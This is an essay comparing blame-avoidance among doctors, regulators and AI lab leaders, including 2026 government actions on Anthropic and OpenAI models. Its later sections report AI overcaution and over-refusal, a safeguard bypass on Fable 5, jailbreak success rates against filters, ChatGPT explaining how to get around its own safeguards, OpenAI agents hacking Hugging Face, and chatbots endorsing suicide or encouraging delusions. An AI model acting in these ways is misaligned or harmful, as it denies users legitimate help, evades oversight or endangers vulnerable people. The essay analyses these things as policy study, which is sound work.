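Doctors can have more reason to be careful when they answer only for their own mistakes than when they share blame with others, even if they expect to lose the same amount. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a doctor makes a harmful mistake with 2% of patients, and so do the hospital's nurses. A doctor who answers only for their own mistakes, and personally loses 100 for each, expects to lose 2 per patient. A doctor who bears half the blame for their own mistakes and half for the nurses' also expects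 to lose 2. If each doctor takes more care and halves their own mistakes, the first doctor's expected loss falls to 1 and the second's to 1.5, so the first gains twice as much from being careful.

Other research on births doesn't consistently support Currie and MacLeod. Courtemanche and Garuccio counted ten findings that liability reforms reduced caesareans and other intensive procedures, ten that the reforms increased them, and 30 with no clear effect. The evidence on joint liability is more favourable, with six findings of better birth outcomes, three of no effect and none of harm. Frakes and Gruber also found more caesareans among military patients who couldn't sue. Military doctors are often salaried, so higher fees probably don't fully explain that result, though saving time might.

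In 2002 China's Supreme People's Court shifted the burden of proof in medical cases from patients to doctors and hospitals. *The social justice dilemma of liability allocation in medical damage* reports that some hospitals turned to defensive medicine under the pressure. A hospital that must prove it did nothing wrong has a strong reason to order tests that will help its defence in court.

### Does the threat of lawsuits improve care?

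*Malpractice Liability and Health Care Quality* (Mello, Frakes and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 37 studies, most of which found no link between the risk of liability and the quality of care. The review found no evidence that liability risk was linked to avoidable hospital stays or readmissions. Of 12 studies that used other measures, such as patient satisfaction and safety indicators, seven found no link and five found a link in some analyses.

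Sage and Underhill largely accept the conclusion but point out weaknesses in the evidence. Of the 37 studies, 21 measured legal pressure at least partly by the number or cost of claims, or by the cost of insurance. Bad care leads to claims, so these studies could make liability look useless or harmful even if it was making doctors more careful. Mello and colleagues also pooled studies of legal changes, some of them subtle, with studies of claims and insurance premiums, and this pooling may have hidden real effects.

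Liability may also have little effect because being careful does not reliably protect doctors from blame. Kessler cites research on New York hospitals in the 1980s, which found that only one in 15 patients injured through negligence received compensation, and that five-sixths of the cases that led to compensation showed no evidence of negligence. If these figures are roughly right, careless doctors will usually escape liability, and careful ones may still have to pay. Sage and Underhill add that shame leads many doctors to see a claim as almost a criminal accusation, which makes them less open about what went wrong.

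Raising the legal standard of care may improve care more than raising the penalty does. Frakes and Jena (2016), in *Does Medical Malpractice Law Improve Health Care Quality?*, studied states that changed how courts decide whether a doctor was negligent. They found that care may improve when the law demands a higher clinical standard, but found no evidence that capping damages makes it worse. Courtemanche and Garuccio add that care improved in areas where it had been poor, with no detectable change where it was already good.

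Their own review also concludes that caps generally don't harm patients, and that many of the services caps eliminate were therefore defensive. The Kentucky Hospital Association, whose members benefit from limits on lawsuits, helped fund the review. Some of the research it covers suggests otherwise. One study found more deaths from medical or surgical complications, and another found more patient safety incidents.

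Sage and Underhill favour moving the main responsibility from individual doctors to hospitals, because many errors come from how hospitals organise care. A frightened surgeon can only work around a confusing handover procedure, but a hospital can change it. A hospital can also set up a programme for disclosing errors to patients.

### Doctors and lab leaders compared

A malpractice case usually involves one patient and a record of who treated them, and other doctors can testify about what a competent colleague would have done. AI lab leaders may go years without a serious accident and then face one that hurts thousands of people. Investigators may have to work out how much of the harm came from the model, the company that built a product on it, and the person who misused it. Courts also have no settled professional standard for how much testing is enough.

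The percentages from medicine don't carry over to AI. Frakes and Gruber could look for defensive care because they had records on millions of people and could check whether patients who received less of it died sooner. A few dozen model releases are too few for the same kind of analysis.

The finding that people respond to blame even when insurance covers the damages probably applies to AI decision makers too, but their response will depend on who loses from caution. An official who delays a model resembles a doctor who orders a scan on someone else's insurance, because the lab and its users bear most of the loss. A lab chief, who gives up revenue by delaying, is more like an obstetrician who earns more from a caesarean. Fear of blame discourages the lab chief from taking a profitable risk, so weakening that fear could make people less safe. But the lab chief may still order pointless tests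 if they are cheap and don't delay the launch.

AI labs could also practise avoidance. After the Seattle family's lawsuit over ChatGPT's alleged advice on seizure medication, a lab could try to improve the accuracy of its chatbot's medical answers, or it could make the chatbot refuse all questions about medicines. Refusing would reduce the risk of a similar lawsuit, but some users would lose useful advice, much as patients lose access to care when a surgeon gives up trauma surgery.

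Lab leaders may also be worse than doctors at judging which conduct leads to blame. Sage and Underhill say that doctors learn about liability mainly from rumours, anecdotes, insurance premiums and political campaigns, even though lawsuits against doctors are common. Lab leaders have only a few cases to learn from, so one famous lawsuit could change what every lab does.

Currie and MacLeod's results suggest making each company answer for its own mistakes, but this works only if investigators can tell which company made which mistake. It can also leave victims without full compensation if the company most at fault is bankrupt.

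Research on clinical standards suggests that a clear, demanding rule for testing AI models could do more than larger damages. Frakes and Jena note that malpractice law has often defined adequate care by the profession's own customs. If courts did the same with AI, a few frontier labs would in effect write their own standard, and a lab that did little testing could defend itself by showing that its rivals did no more.

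## How regulators and other officials act when they fear blame

Critics have argued for decades that fear of blame makes drug regulators too slow. A drug regulator decides for everyone who has a disease, while a doctor usually decides about one patient at a time. An official who approves an AI model similarly decides for everyone who might use it or be harmed by its misuse.

### Drug approval

A reviewer at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) who fears blame has a good reason to ask for one more trial before approving a drug. If the FDA approves a harmful drug, the victims can be identified, and they have medical records and lawyers to support their complaints. Some patients also die because the agency delays a good drug, but nobody can say which ones the drug would have saved, and their families usually blame the disease.

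A reviewer can even become famous for delaying a drug. In the early 1960s Frances Kelsey of the FDA refused to approve thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects in thousands of children in other countries. President Kennedy gave her a medal, and in 1962 Congress began to require companies to prove that a new drug was effective as well as safe.

The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1973 that this law had done patients more harm than good. He found that far fewer new drugs reached the market after 1962 than he would have expected from earlier trends. He also found little sign that companies had been selling many useless drugs before the law, so he concluded that patients had lost good drugs and gained little protection. But fewer new drugs appeared in other countries during those years too, so the law probably doesn't explain the whole decline.

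In *Reputation and Power* (2010), the political scientist Daniel Carpenter attributes the FDA's caution to its need to protect its reputation. Doctors prescribe a new drug partly because they trust the agency that approved it, and one disastrous approval can destroy trust that took decades to build. The FDA can also correct a delay quietly by approving the drug later, but to withdraw an approved drug it has to admit in public that it was wrong.

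Concern for reputation can also make officials act faster. Carpenter's earlier research found that the FDA moved faster on drugs for diseases with well-funded patient groups and more press coverage. When AIDS activists protested outside the agency's headquarters in 1988, they drew attention to the people waiting for treatment, and officials had to fear blame for delay as well. Like the electricity companies in Leaver's study, the activists could make one kind of mistake damaging for the official who made it.

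Peltzman and Carpenter give reasons why approval might be too strict, but no method for working out how strict it should be. Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019), in *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, weighed the harm of approving an ineffective drug against the harm of rejecting an effective one, using American data on how much damage each disease causes. By convention, an ineffective drug should have no more than a 2.5% chance of passing its trial. Lowering that limit keeps out more ineffective drugs, but in a trial of fixed size it also keeps out more effective ones.

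Suppose companies test 1,000 useless drugs and 1,000 good ones, in trials large enough for 80% of the good drugs to pass at the 2.5% standard. The FDA would approve 25 useless drugs and reject 200 good ones. If it relaxed the standard to 25%, it would approve 250 useless drugs but reject only about 17 good ones. Patients would benefit from the change if rejecting a good drug did more than about 1.2 times as much harm as approving a useless one. If the FDA instead tightened the standard to 1%, it would reject 15 more useless drugs but also about 117 more good ones. Patients would benefit from that change only if approving a useless drug did more than about eight times as much harm as rejecting a good one.

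In a 2015 version of the paper, Montazerhodjat and Lo calculated how high a chance of approving an ineffective drug regulators should accept. For pancreatic cancer, which is usually fatal and had no existing therapy in their analysis, the best limit was 27.9%. For prostate cancer, which is less deadly, they found that a limit of 2.5% was too lax.

The prostate cancer result is hard to explain by FDA officials' fear of approving bad drugs alone, because that fear should make the standard too strict for every disease. Using one number for very different diseases seems more consistent with officials wanting a rule they can cite. But scientists outside government use the same convention. The FDA also accepts weaker evidence for some drugs against deadly diseases, so its actual standard varies more than the calculation assumes.

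The FDA has since drafted guidance on Bayesian methods, which allow researchers to combine a trial's results with earlier evidence. Officials could use these methods to set a different standard for each disease. However, *FDA guidance on Bayesian clinical trials* (2026), a commentary on the draft, notes that the draft's first proposed approach is still to calibrate trials to the rate of false approvals.

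### Ethics boards after the shutdowns

American universities have boards that review research on human subjects before it starts. Between 1999 and 2001, federal officials temporarily suspended research at several universities. At Duke in 1999, officials complained mostly about the board's procedures and records. At Johns Hopkins in 2001, they acted after a healthy volunteer, Ellen Roche, died in an asthma study.

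A suspension could stop hundreds of studies at once, including many that nobody had criticised. A board member elsewhere could draw two lessons from this: look harder for studies that might kill someone, and keep better minutes, since federal inspectors could check minutes much more easily than judgement. Critics such as the physician Simon Whitney say that boards mostly learned the second lesson, and that researchers now face longer consent forms and slower reviews with little gain in safety. The critics rely heavily on individual cases, though. Serious injuries in research are rare, so even a board that had become much better at preventing them would have trouble proving it.

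### Surveys of officials

Florian Artinger and colleagues asked managers in a public administration how often they had chosen an option they considered second-best for the organisation because it protected them personally. Most admitted doing so in at least one of their important decisions of the past year. Like the survey of Pennsylvania doctors, this study shows that defensive decisions are common but doesn't measure how much damage they do.

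Fear of blame doesn't make every official stricter. *Blaming the bureaucrat* (Klijn, de Boer and colleagues, 2020) surveyed 507 inspectors at the Netherlands Food and Product Safety Authority. Those who felt more at risk of blame enforced the rules slightly less formally and coercively, and they took more account of what their colleagues and supervisors thought. The amount of media attention they perceived made no significant difference.

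An inspector who checks with colleagues before acting can later say that everyone agreed. Companies herd in a similar way when they release a model because a rival did. But the survey took place at one time, so inspectors could also feel more exposed because they depart from the formal rules. Klijn and colleagues suggest that the media matter less to inspectors than to politicians because the public rarely sees inspectors' work. If so, the officials who approve AI models are probably more like politicians, since just one of their decisions can make international news.

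Ritchie, in *Resistance to change in government*, is sceptical that officials are too cautious. He accepts that a culture of blame could lead them to prefer the status quo, but finds the evidence mostly anecdotal and largely from people with an interest in the claim. Officials who complain about blame may want more freedom and less scrutiny. He also objects to using private companies as the benchmark, because they have often taken risks that were excessive for society. An official who moves more slowly than the head of an AI lab may therefore be right.

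He adds that formal procedures can encourage cautious people to propose new ideas, because they are only partly responsible if an idea fails. The same shared responsibility that lets executives neglect testing could therefore help an official approve a useful model that no one would dare to approve alone.

### Scrutiny in Italy, Brazil and Chile

Italians call officials' reluctance to approve things *paura della firma*, the fear of signing. An official who signed a contract or a building permit could be prosecuted for abuse of office, a vaguely defined crime, and the state's auditors could seek repayment from the official for any money lost. Most investigations for abuse of office didn't end in a conviction, but an official could still spend years under investigation.

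In 2020 the Italian government narrowed the crime of abuse of office. It also temporarily stopped the auditors from making officials pay for losses they caused by acting with gross negligence, but officials who caused a loss by failing to act stayed liable. This lowered the penalty for acting relative to the penalty for waiting, and that ratio determines when an approver says yes in the earlier calculations. Parliament abolished the crime in 2024, and critics object that citizens lost a protection against favouritism. It is hard to say how much faster officials became, because they were also under pressure to approve projects with money from the European Union's recovery fund in the same period.

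Audits provide better evidence because researchers can compare officials who faced more scrutiny with similar officials who faced less. Guilherme Lichand and colleagues studied audits of federal health spending by Brazilian municipalities. The audits reduced corruption, but the municipalities also spent less, and some measures of health provision got worse. Honest officials may have stopped buying things because they feared that auditors would treat a procedural mistake as a crime. Corrupt officials may also have lost interest in purchases they could no longer profit from. Protecting honest officials would help only if fear caused some of the decline.

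In Chile, Maria Paula Gerardino and colleagues found that public bodies facing more audits bought less through auctions and more through direct contracts with a chosen supplier. Most people would want audits to have the opposite effect, since auctions are more open to competition. But an auction involves more steps than a direct contract, so auditors have more rules to check and find more mistakes. Officials could reduce their risk of criticism by using direct contracts, even though these are less transparent.

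An AI regulator who punished every gap in a lab's safety tests could have the same effect, because labs that ran long, ambitious tests would give inspectors more to criticise than labs that ran a few simple ones.

### Bank supervisors who waited

The same fear can make officials too lenient when being strict would mean reversing an earlier decision. During the American savings and loan crisis of the 1980s, supervisors let many insolvent savings institutions stay open for years. Closing one meant revealing how large its losses had become under official supervision, and facing angry owners and their friends in Congress. If supervisors waited, they could hope that the institution would recover, or at least that it would not collapse until someone else held their job.

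Waiting made the losses larger. The owners of an insolvent institution had little of their own money left to lose, so they could gamble on risky loans, and taxpayers eventually paid for many of the failures. By waiting, the supervisors were gambling too. Ritchie mentions psychological research in which people who normally avoid risk start to take it when all their options are bad, as they are for a supervisor with an insolvent bank.

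Arnoud Boot and Anjan Thakor showed in a 1993 model that supervisors who want to look competent may close banks later than the public would like, because a closure suggests they monitored the bank badly. Supervisors in the 1980s had another reason to wait, since the government's insurance fund didn't have enough money to repay depositors at every failed institution.

In 1991 Congress required supervisors to intervene once a bank's capital fell below set levels. Under such a rule, supervisors only have to explain their timing if they delay. An official who has approved an AI model and then sees early signs of trouble might need a similar rule.

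### The withdrawal of two Anthropic models

President Trump set up the American system for reviewing AI models in an executive order of June 2, 2026, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). He told officials to design a voluntary framework that would let developers give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to "other trusted partners". He added that this part of the order did not authorise mandatory licensing.

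A voluntary system is convenient for officials who fear blame. If a company delays a model after a quiet request, no official has signed a refusal. Three departments design the framework together and consult three other offices, so it would also be hard to say who was responsible for a bad release. But the government may have had little choice about making the system voluntary. Just Security's legal analysis of the order points out that officials could not lawfully have required permits without citing an existing law or getting a new one from Congress. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that a voluntary system may miss dangerous models if major developers decline to take part or the reviews are too short.

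The government's first big decision came ten days later, and it was compulsory. On June 9 the frontier lab Anthropic released Fable 5, a version of its Mythos 5 model with added safeguards against its use for hacking. American and British officials had reviewed Fable beforehand. According to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, then found a way around some of the safeguards, and Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about it on June 11.

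The next day officials told Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model. The company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the bypass was narrow. Shortly after 5 p.m., Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent a letter requiring Anthropic to get government approval before any foreign national could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5, and warned of civil and criminal penalties. Anthropic had no effective way to check its users' nationality, so it took both models offline for everyone that evening.

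Officials cited national security to justify the order. They told Politico, in *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026), that they had consulted the National Security Agency (NSA) about Amazon's findings and that Amodei had refused to take the problem seriously. A senior White House official said they had begged the company for hours to cooperate, called export controls "a last resort", and said that "our hands were tied". A person close to Anthropic denied that any begging took place and said the company was given a 90-minute deadline and no details of the threat.

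Reporters and critics have proposed other motives. In Semafor's *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, unnamed sources link the order to a suspicion that a Chinese group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic says the White House never raised this with the company (Nolan, 2026, *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down Anthropic's model*). Herrera and Nolan also cite a Washington Post report that the NSA had been pushing for emergency export controls before Fable came out, partly because Anthropic had given Mythos to a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of links to China. This would help explain why Lutnick restricted Mythos as well as Fable, since Amazon's bypass concerned Fable's safeguards.

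Others suspect that officials held a grudge against Anthropic. Earlier in the year, the Pentagon had labelled the company a supply chain risk after it refused to let the military use its models for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, denied any connection between the two disputes. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* concludes that it is hard to tell whether officials were worried about safety or wanted to crush a company they disliked.

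No official has said that fear of blame played a part, so that explanation is an inference, though the circumstances are consistent with it. After Jassy's call, Bessent could no longer say that nobody had warned him. If criminals had used the bypass to attack a bank the following week, investigators would have found a dated warning from the head of one of the world's largest companies and a confirmation from the NSA. If the bypass turned out to be trivial, Anthropic and its customers would bear most of the harm from the withdrawal. The remark about tied hands also resembles how the politicians Weaver describes give up discretion to avoid blame, since Lutnick had a choice about whether to send the letter.

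But officials who cared only about preventing an attack might have done the same, because a warning that the NSA confirmed would have made them more worried too. According to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026), Bessent had already raised concerns about what Mythos could do to the financial sector. If he and Lutnick mainly wanted to protect themselves, they also had a reason to do nothing, because a recall drew attention to the review Fable had just been through. A person close to Anthropic told Politico that in several conversations the government had not objected to the release. Bank supervisors in a similar position often waited, although they found it harder to blame an uncooperative company.

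Outsiders can't easily judge whether the withdrawal was real caution either. Anthropic said people could get the same results with other available models, but an administration official said no other model on the market had reached Mythos's level. The bypass may have been dangerous, but restricting the models carried risks too, because companies also used them to find and repair flaws in their software. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reports that nearly 150 security leaders signed an open letter asking the government to reverse its decision. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* is very critical of the administration but concedes that the action may have been legitimate.

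The security leaders' letter also shows how this case differed from drug approval. Patients rarely know what they are missing when the FDA delays a drug, but Fable's users had worked with it for three days and could describe what they had lost. Lutnick lifted the controls on June 30, telling Anthropic that a licence was "no longer required", according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Anthropic began restoring access on July 1. The protests may have hastened the decision, but Anthropic's engineers had also spent weeks negotiating with officials over the safeguards.

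On June 26, while the controls were still in force, OpenAI released its next model, GPT-5.6, only to a small group of partners and said publicly that the government had requested this. Sam Altman called it "bad news". Officials had not formally refused anything, but by naming them Altman made sure that disappointed customers knew whom to blame. The government agreed to a wider release within two weeks. The Center for American Progress argues that after what had happened to Anthropic, no company could treat such a request as voluntary, and that the government was in effect licensing models.

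### The unpublished framework

Officials finished the voluntary framework around August 1. They went through it with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and other companies on August 4, but declined to publish it (Forlini, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, 2026). The framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks but doesn't clearly define "state-of-the-art", sources told Axios (*Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework*, 2026). Some companies worried that firms left out of the briefing would not volunteer for a review they knew so little about (Semafor, *White House's AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns*).

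Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act and sued on September 1 to enforce the request. The group also wanted to know which companies were taking part and what legal authority the government was relying on (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). The government produced 132 pages that month, but Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, thought the pages revealed the framework only "very partly". Protect Democracy then agreed to narrow its request, but officials still declined to produce the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

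Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) reports that on October 30 officials refused to release any of the 30 records they had found, which total 60 pages. They withheld the seven-page framework itself partly because they said its release could cause "grave damage to national security". They withheld a draft of the executive order as confidential advice to the president. The other 28 records were emails and a letter to AI labs about which partners could use a model before its release, and officials said the partners' names came from the labs' confidential customer lists.

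Some of this secrecy is reasonable. A lab's customer list is commercially sensitive, and a hacker could learn from the details of a cybersecurity test. The Cato Institute, which favours limited government, accepts that officials may need to keep such details classified, but warns that the secrecy invites suspicions of favouritism whether they approve a model or block it. Officials told Protect Democracy that they could not release even part of any record. That is more plausible for a customer list than for the whole framework, which presumably includes some ordinary procedure.

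Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*, notes that outsiders still don't know which models the framework covers. Secrecy can protect officials from blame, because nobody outside can show that an approval broke a rule they have never seen. That doesn't prove officials kept the framework secret to avoid blame, and secrecy also means that an official who delays a model can't defend the decision by pointing to a published standard.

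Prat's defence of confidential advice also requires outsiders to find out later whether officials were right, and they may not. Officials told the government's main AI testing unit to pause its public reports on models, according to Wall Street Journal reporting cited in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Sources told Axios that the framework also has no process for companies to report publicly on real-world incidents that their models cause before release (*Scoop: Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines*, 2026). An official who let a lab carry on with a dangerous model might therefore never have to explain why.

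## What lab leaders are blamed for when they release or hold back a model

Lab leaders risk blame both for releasing a harmful model and for falling behind their rivals. The kind of blame they fear more can change within months, as it did at Google.

### Google's caution before and after ChatGPT

Google had built capable chatbots before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, but had not opened them to the public. At a staff meeting that December, an employee asked whether the company had missed its chance. CNBC reported that Jeff Dean, then the head of Google's AI research, said wrong answers carried more "reputational risk" for Google, so it was moving "more conservatively than a small startup". This was partly a worry about blame and partly about harm. Billions of people relied on Google to look things up, so a Google chatbot that invented facts could have misled far more people than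 one from an unknown company.

Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, two months later. In an advertisement, Bard got a fact about a space telescope wrong, and Google's parent company lost about $100 billion of market value in a day. Dean had been right about the danger to Google's reputation, but the company opened Bard to the public in March 2023. According to Bloomberg, a manager responsible for AI ethics overruled staff who thought Bard wasn't ready. She replied she had passed on their concerns to a group of senior leaders, who approved a limited, experimental launch.

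Bard still invented facts in March. The main change since the previous autumn was that ChatGPT had become hugely popular, so Google's leaders now had to fear blame for being late.

### Refusals and disclaimers

A lab can also be cautious about what a model says after its release. People who get a useless refusal usually try another chatbot, while a dangerous answer can end up in a newspaper or a lawsuit. Labs therefore have some of the drug reviewer's incentive to say no too often.

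Paul Röttger and colleagues used XSTest to measure over-refusal, with 250 harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process (stop a computer program). Some models from 2023, especially Meta's Llama 2, refused many of them. Refusing such questions protects no one, but over-refusal isn't always an attempt to avoid blame. Using a larger test, OR-Bench, Justin Cui and colleagues found that models that refused dangerous requests more often generally refused harmless ones more often too, so a lab may have to accept some pointless refusals to prevent real harm.

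Labs have since reduced refusals of harmless requests. In 2025 Anthropic reported that its Claude 4 models refused well under 1% of such requests in its own tests. The rate is probably higher for virologists and security researchers, whose ordinary questions resemble dangerous ones. OpenAI had trained its earlier models to either comply or refuse. With GPT-5 that August, it began rewarding the model for giving as much help as it safely could, such as a general explanation without the exact quantities.

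Sonali Sharma and colleagues put medical questions to successive generations of models and found that about 26% of answers carried a medical disclaimer in 2022, but only about 1% did in 2025. Fear of lawsuits should have made disclaimers more common, since labs can add them with almost no effort. Labs may have judged that the models had become more accurate, or that users found the warnings annoying. Some users lost a useful reminder to see a doctor, though users would soon have learned to ignore a warning that appeared on every answer.

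### Emotional conversations after the lawsuits

In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had killed himself, sued OpenAI and Altman, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him. Within weeks OpenAI announced parental controls and said it would train ChatGPT not to discuss suicide with teenagers, even in fiction. In November Character.AI, which had been sued over the deaths of young users, barred under-18s from open-ended conversations with its companion chatbots.

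In October Altman wrote that OpenAI had made ChatGPT "pretty restrictive" because of concerns about mental health. He conceded that the restrictions had made it less useful and enjoyable for many people who had no mental health problems, and said the company would relax them.

There is some evidence that the models became safer. Transluce, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, tested several generations of chatbots on 690,853 simulated users in distress. Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought* reports that older models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google explicitly endorsed suicide in 2 to 3% of cases, while their current models never did. OpenAI's older GPT-4o encouraged delusions in 82% of conversations, and GPT-5.6 Sol did so in about 6%. The newer models also more often checked whether users were safe and helped them reach other people.

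Platformer concludes that technology companies are more likely to improve their products when someone might sue them. That is plausible, but Transluce's comparison can't separate the effect of the lawsuits from that of generally better training, press coverage or the distress of staff who read about the deaths. It also can't show whether fewer people died, because the users were simulated. Still, the improvement seems to have gone beyond ending every difficult conversation with a helpline number, which a lab could have done if it cared only about its defence in court.

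Character.AI's ban is like a surgeon giving up trauma cases. It removes the company's riskiest users, who are teenagers, but some of them will switch to a different chatbot that may have weaker safeguards.

### Safeguards without proof of danger

Anthropic's safety framework requires stronger safeguards for any model that could significantly help someone with basic technical training to make a biological, chemical or nuclear weapon. In February 2025, days before the planned release of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, senior safety staff warned Amodei that without the right safeguards the model might help people create bioweapons, according to Bloomberg Businessweek. Anthropic was rushing to keep up with its competitors. It released the model later that month under its ordinary safeguards, but said the model after it might well need stronger ones.

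In May Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with the stronger safeguards, although it had not established that the model was dangerous enough to require them. In one trial, people who used the model to plan how to acquire a bioweapon scored about two and a half times as high as people who had only the internet. The company considered that too close to its threshold to rule out the danger. Anthropic was in the same situation as the chief executive with the inconclusive tests, but it found an alternative to delaying the model or releasing it unprotected.

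The safeguards included filters that check conversations for help with weapons. Anthropic's researchers had tested an early version against attempts to trick a model into answering forbidden questions. The attempts succeeded 86% of the time without the filters and 4.4% with them. The filters also made the model refuse an additional 0.38% of ordinary conversations and raised computing costs by about 24%.

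The filters look like real caution on these figures, because they blocked most of the attacks in the test with a modest burden on users, and Anthropic aimed them at a narrow set of weapons. A company that only wanted to avoid blame could have blocked most biology questions. But the filters' benefit depends on whether Opus 4 could have helped someone build a weapon, and the tests of the model did not settle that.

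Fear of blame may still have helped. Anthropic had published its threshold, so if it had released Opus 4 without the filters and somebody had misused the model, critics could have accused the company of breaking its own rules. The framework also gave Amodei a good answer to complaints about the cost.

### OpenAI and the Tumbler Ridge shooting

The attack that killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, took place on February 10, 2026 (Ali, in *B.C. reviewing legal options against OpenAI in Tumbler Ridge tragedy*). OpenAI had banned the shooter's ChatGPT account the previous June but not told the police. Its rule at the time was to refer a user to the police only if reviewers saw an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others. OpenAI said the account had not met that standard, and that reporting people too readily could intrude on their privacy and distress them and their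 families.

Later in February, OpenAI told Canadian ministers that it had relaxed the rule. Reviewers could now refer someone who had not mentioned a target, a method or a time, and the company said it would have reported the shooter under the new rule. It also promised Canadian police a direct contact.

The timing suggests that blame for failing to act prompted the change, though eight deaths would have made anyone rethink the rule. Whether the new rule is better depends on how many harmless people it sends to the police. Suppose OpenAI flags 1,000 accounts for violent talk, and two of the users will attack someone. A strict rule might refer 20 accounts to the police and catch one attacker, while a loose rule might refer 500 and catch both. Under the loose rule, the police would have to investigate 479 more harmless people to find one more attacker.

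That could be worthwhile if the police can stop the attack. In Tumbler Ridge, they had already visited the shooter's home several times and had once removed guns, which were later returned to their owner. But OpenAI's leaders will face far more blame for one missed attacker than for hundreds of wasted inquiries, so they have a reason to prefer the loose rule even if it does more harm than good. To judge the rule, outsiders would need to know both how many accounts OpenAI refers and how many of those referrals the police found useful.

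Referrals also address only part of what OpenAI is accused of. Vennavally-Rao (2026) reports in *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI* that an American journalist who obtained some of the shooter's conversations found that ChatGPT had explained how to get around its own safeguards. Fixing that would require changing the model.

Altman apologised publicly, but British Columbia sued OpenAI in California in September for failing to notify the authorities (Moon (2026), in *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting*). The province also alleges that OpenAI never delivered the safety reforms it had promised (Tech Times UK (2026), in *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting*). British Columbia's attorney general, Niki Sharma, said OpenAI had refused to give her government the shooter's chat history (Weichel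 (2026), in *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*). In October, OpenAI challenged an order from the province's privacy commissioner to produce documents about the shooting (The Canadian Press (2026), in *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order*). Without those records, the public can't judge whether OpenAI's reviewers made a reasonable mistake under the old rule or ignored an obvious threat.

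### Why leaders prefer to slow down together

A lab chief who delays a model alone may lose customers, researchers and investors to a rival, but nobody falls behind if every lab delays. The lab chief in the earlier calculations expected to lose 10 for a harmful release and 36 for falling behind, so they would release at any risk of harm up to 78%. If a joint delay cut the loss for falling behind to 1 while the loss for a harmful release stayed at 10, the limit would drop to 1/11, or about 9%, which was also the right limit for the public.

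But an agreed pace can also make harm easier to excuse. If a lab chief could say after a disaster that every competitor had followed the same schedule, the blame for a harmful release might drop from 10 to 2, and the limit would rise to a third. A joint slowdown is therefore more likely to help if each lab still has to answer for its own models.

Labs have written this worry about rivals into their safety frameworks. OpenAI said in its April 2025 framework that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and check that it did not meaningfully add to the danger. Anthropic's framework at the time had a similar clause. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to stop training more capable models if it could not first put adequate safeguards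 in place. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told *Time* that such one-sided promises made little sense while competitors were racing ahead.

These clauses can be reasonable, because one lab's restraint may protect few people if a rival already offers the same dangerous capability. But a second dangerous model gives attackers another one to try, and the lab that judges whether a rival has made its safeguards pointless also benefits from lowering them. A chief executive who invokes the clause can blame the rival for the decision.

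Labs can still slow down on their own. In August 2026, OpenAI said it would slow development of its Astra model because of cybersecurity concerns (Berkowitz, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*). It had also paused some training after its agents hacked Hugging Face. But both decisions followed serious warnings about OpenAI's own models, and a chief executive can explain a delay more easily when everyone has just seen the danger.

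### The letter and the September essay

On July 28, 2026, more than 1,200 employees of AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They warned that AI systems might soon automate AI research and improve faster than people could understand or control. They wrote that each company and country was "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration". They asked the American government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to pace AI development. Nolan (2026) points out in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that they did not ask any company to slow down immediately.

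Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta signed the letter. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it, and that Altman said OpenAI had helped shape its wording. A chief executive can easily support the letter because none of its requests would immediately cost a lab money. If a disaster followed, the signatories could say they had warned the government, but a prosecutor could also quote the letter to show that they knew of the danger and carried on.

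Most staff did not sign the open letter. thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* quotes a count in which 9.8% of Anthropic's employees, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's signed, based on staff numbers from LinkedIn. The staff numbers include many people who don't work on AI models, and the organisers seem to have concentrated on senior researchers.

In early September, the lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws also urged the labs to coordinate on pacing, in a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026). On September 12, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) called for slower improvements in AI capabilities. He promised that Anthropic would give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, so that they could check its safety practices and report incidents. He said limiting the speed of progress would require industry-wide coordination, some of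 it with government support.

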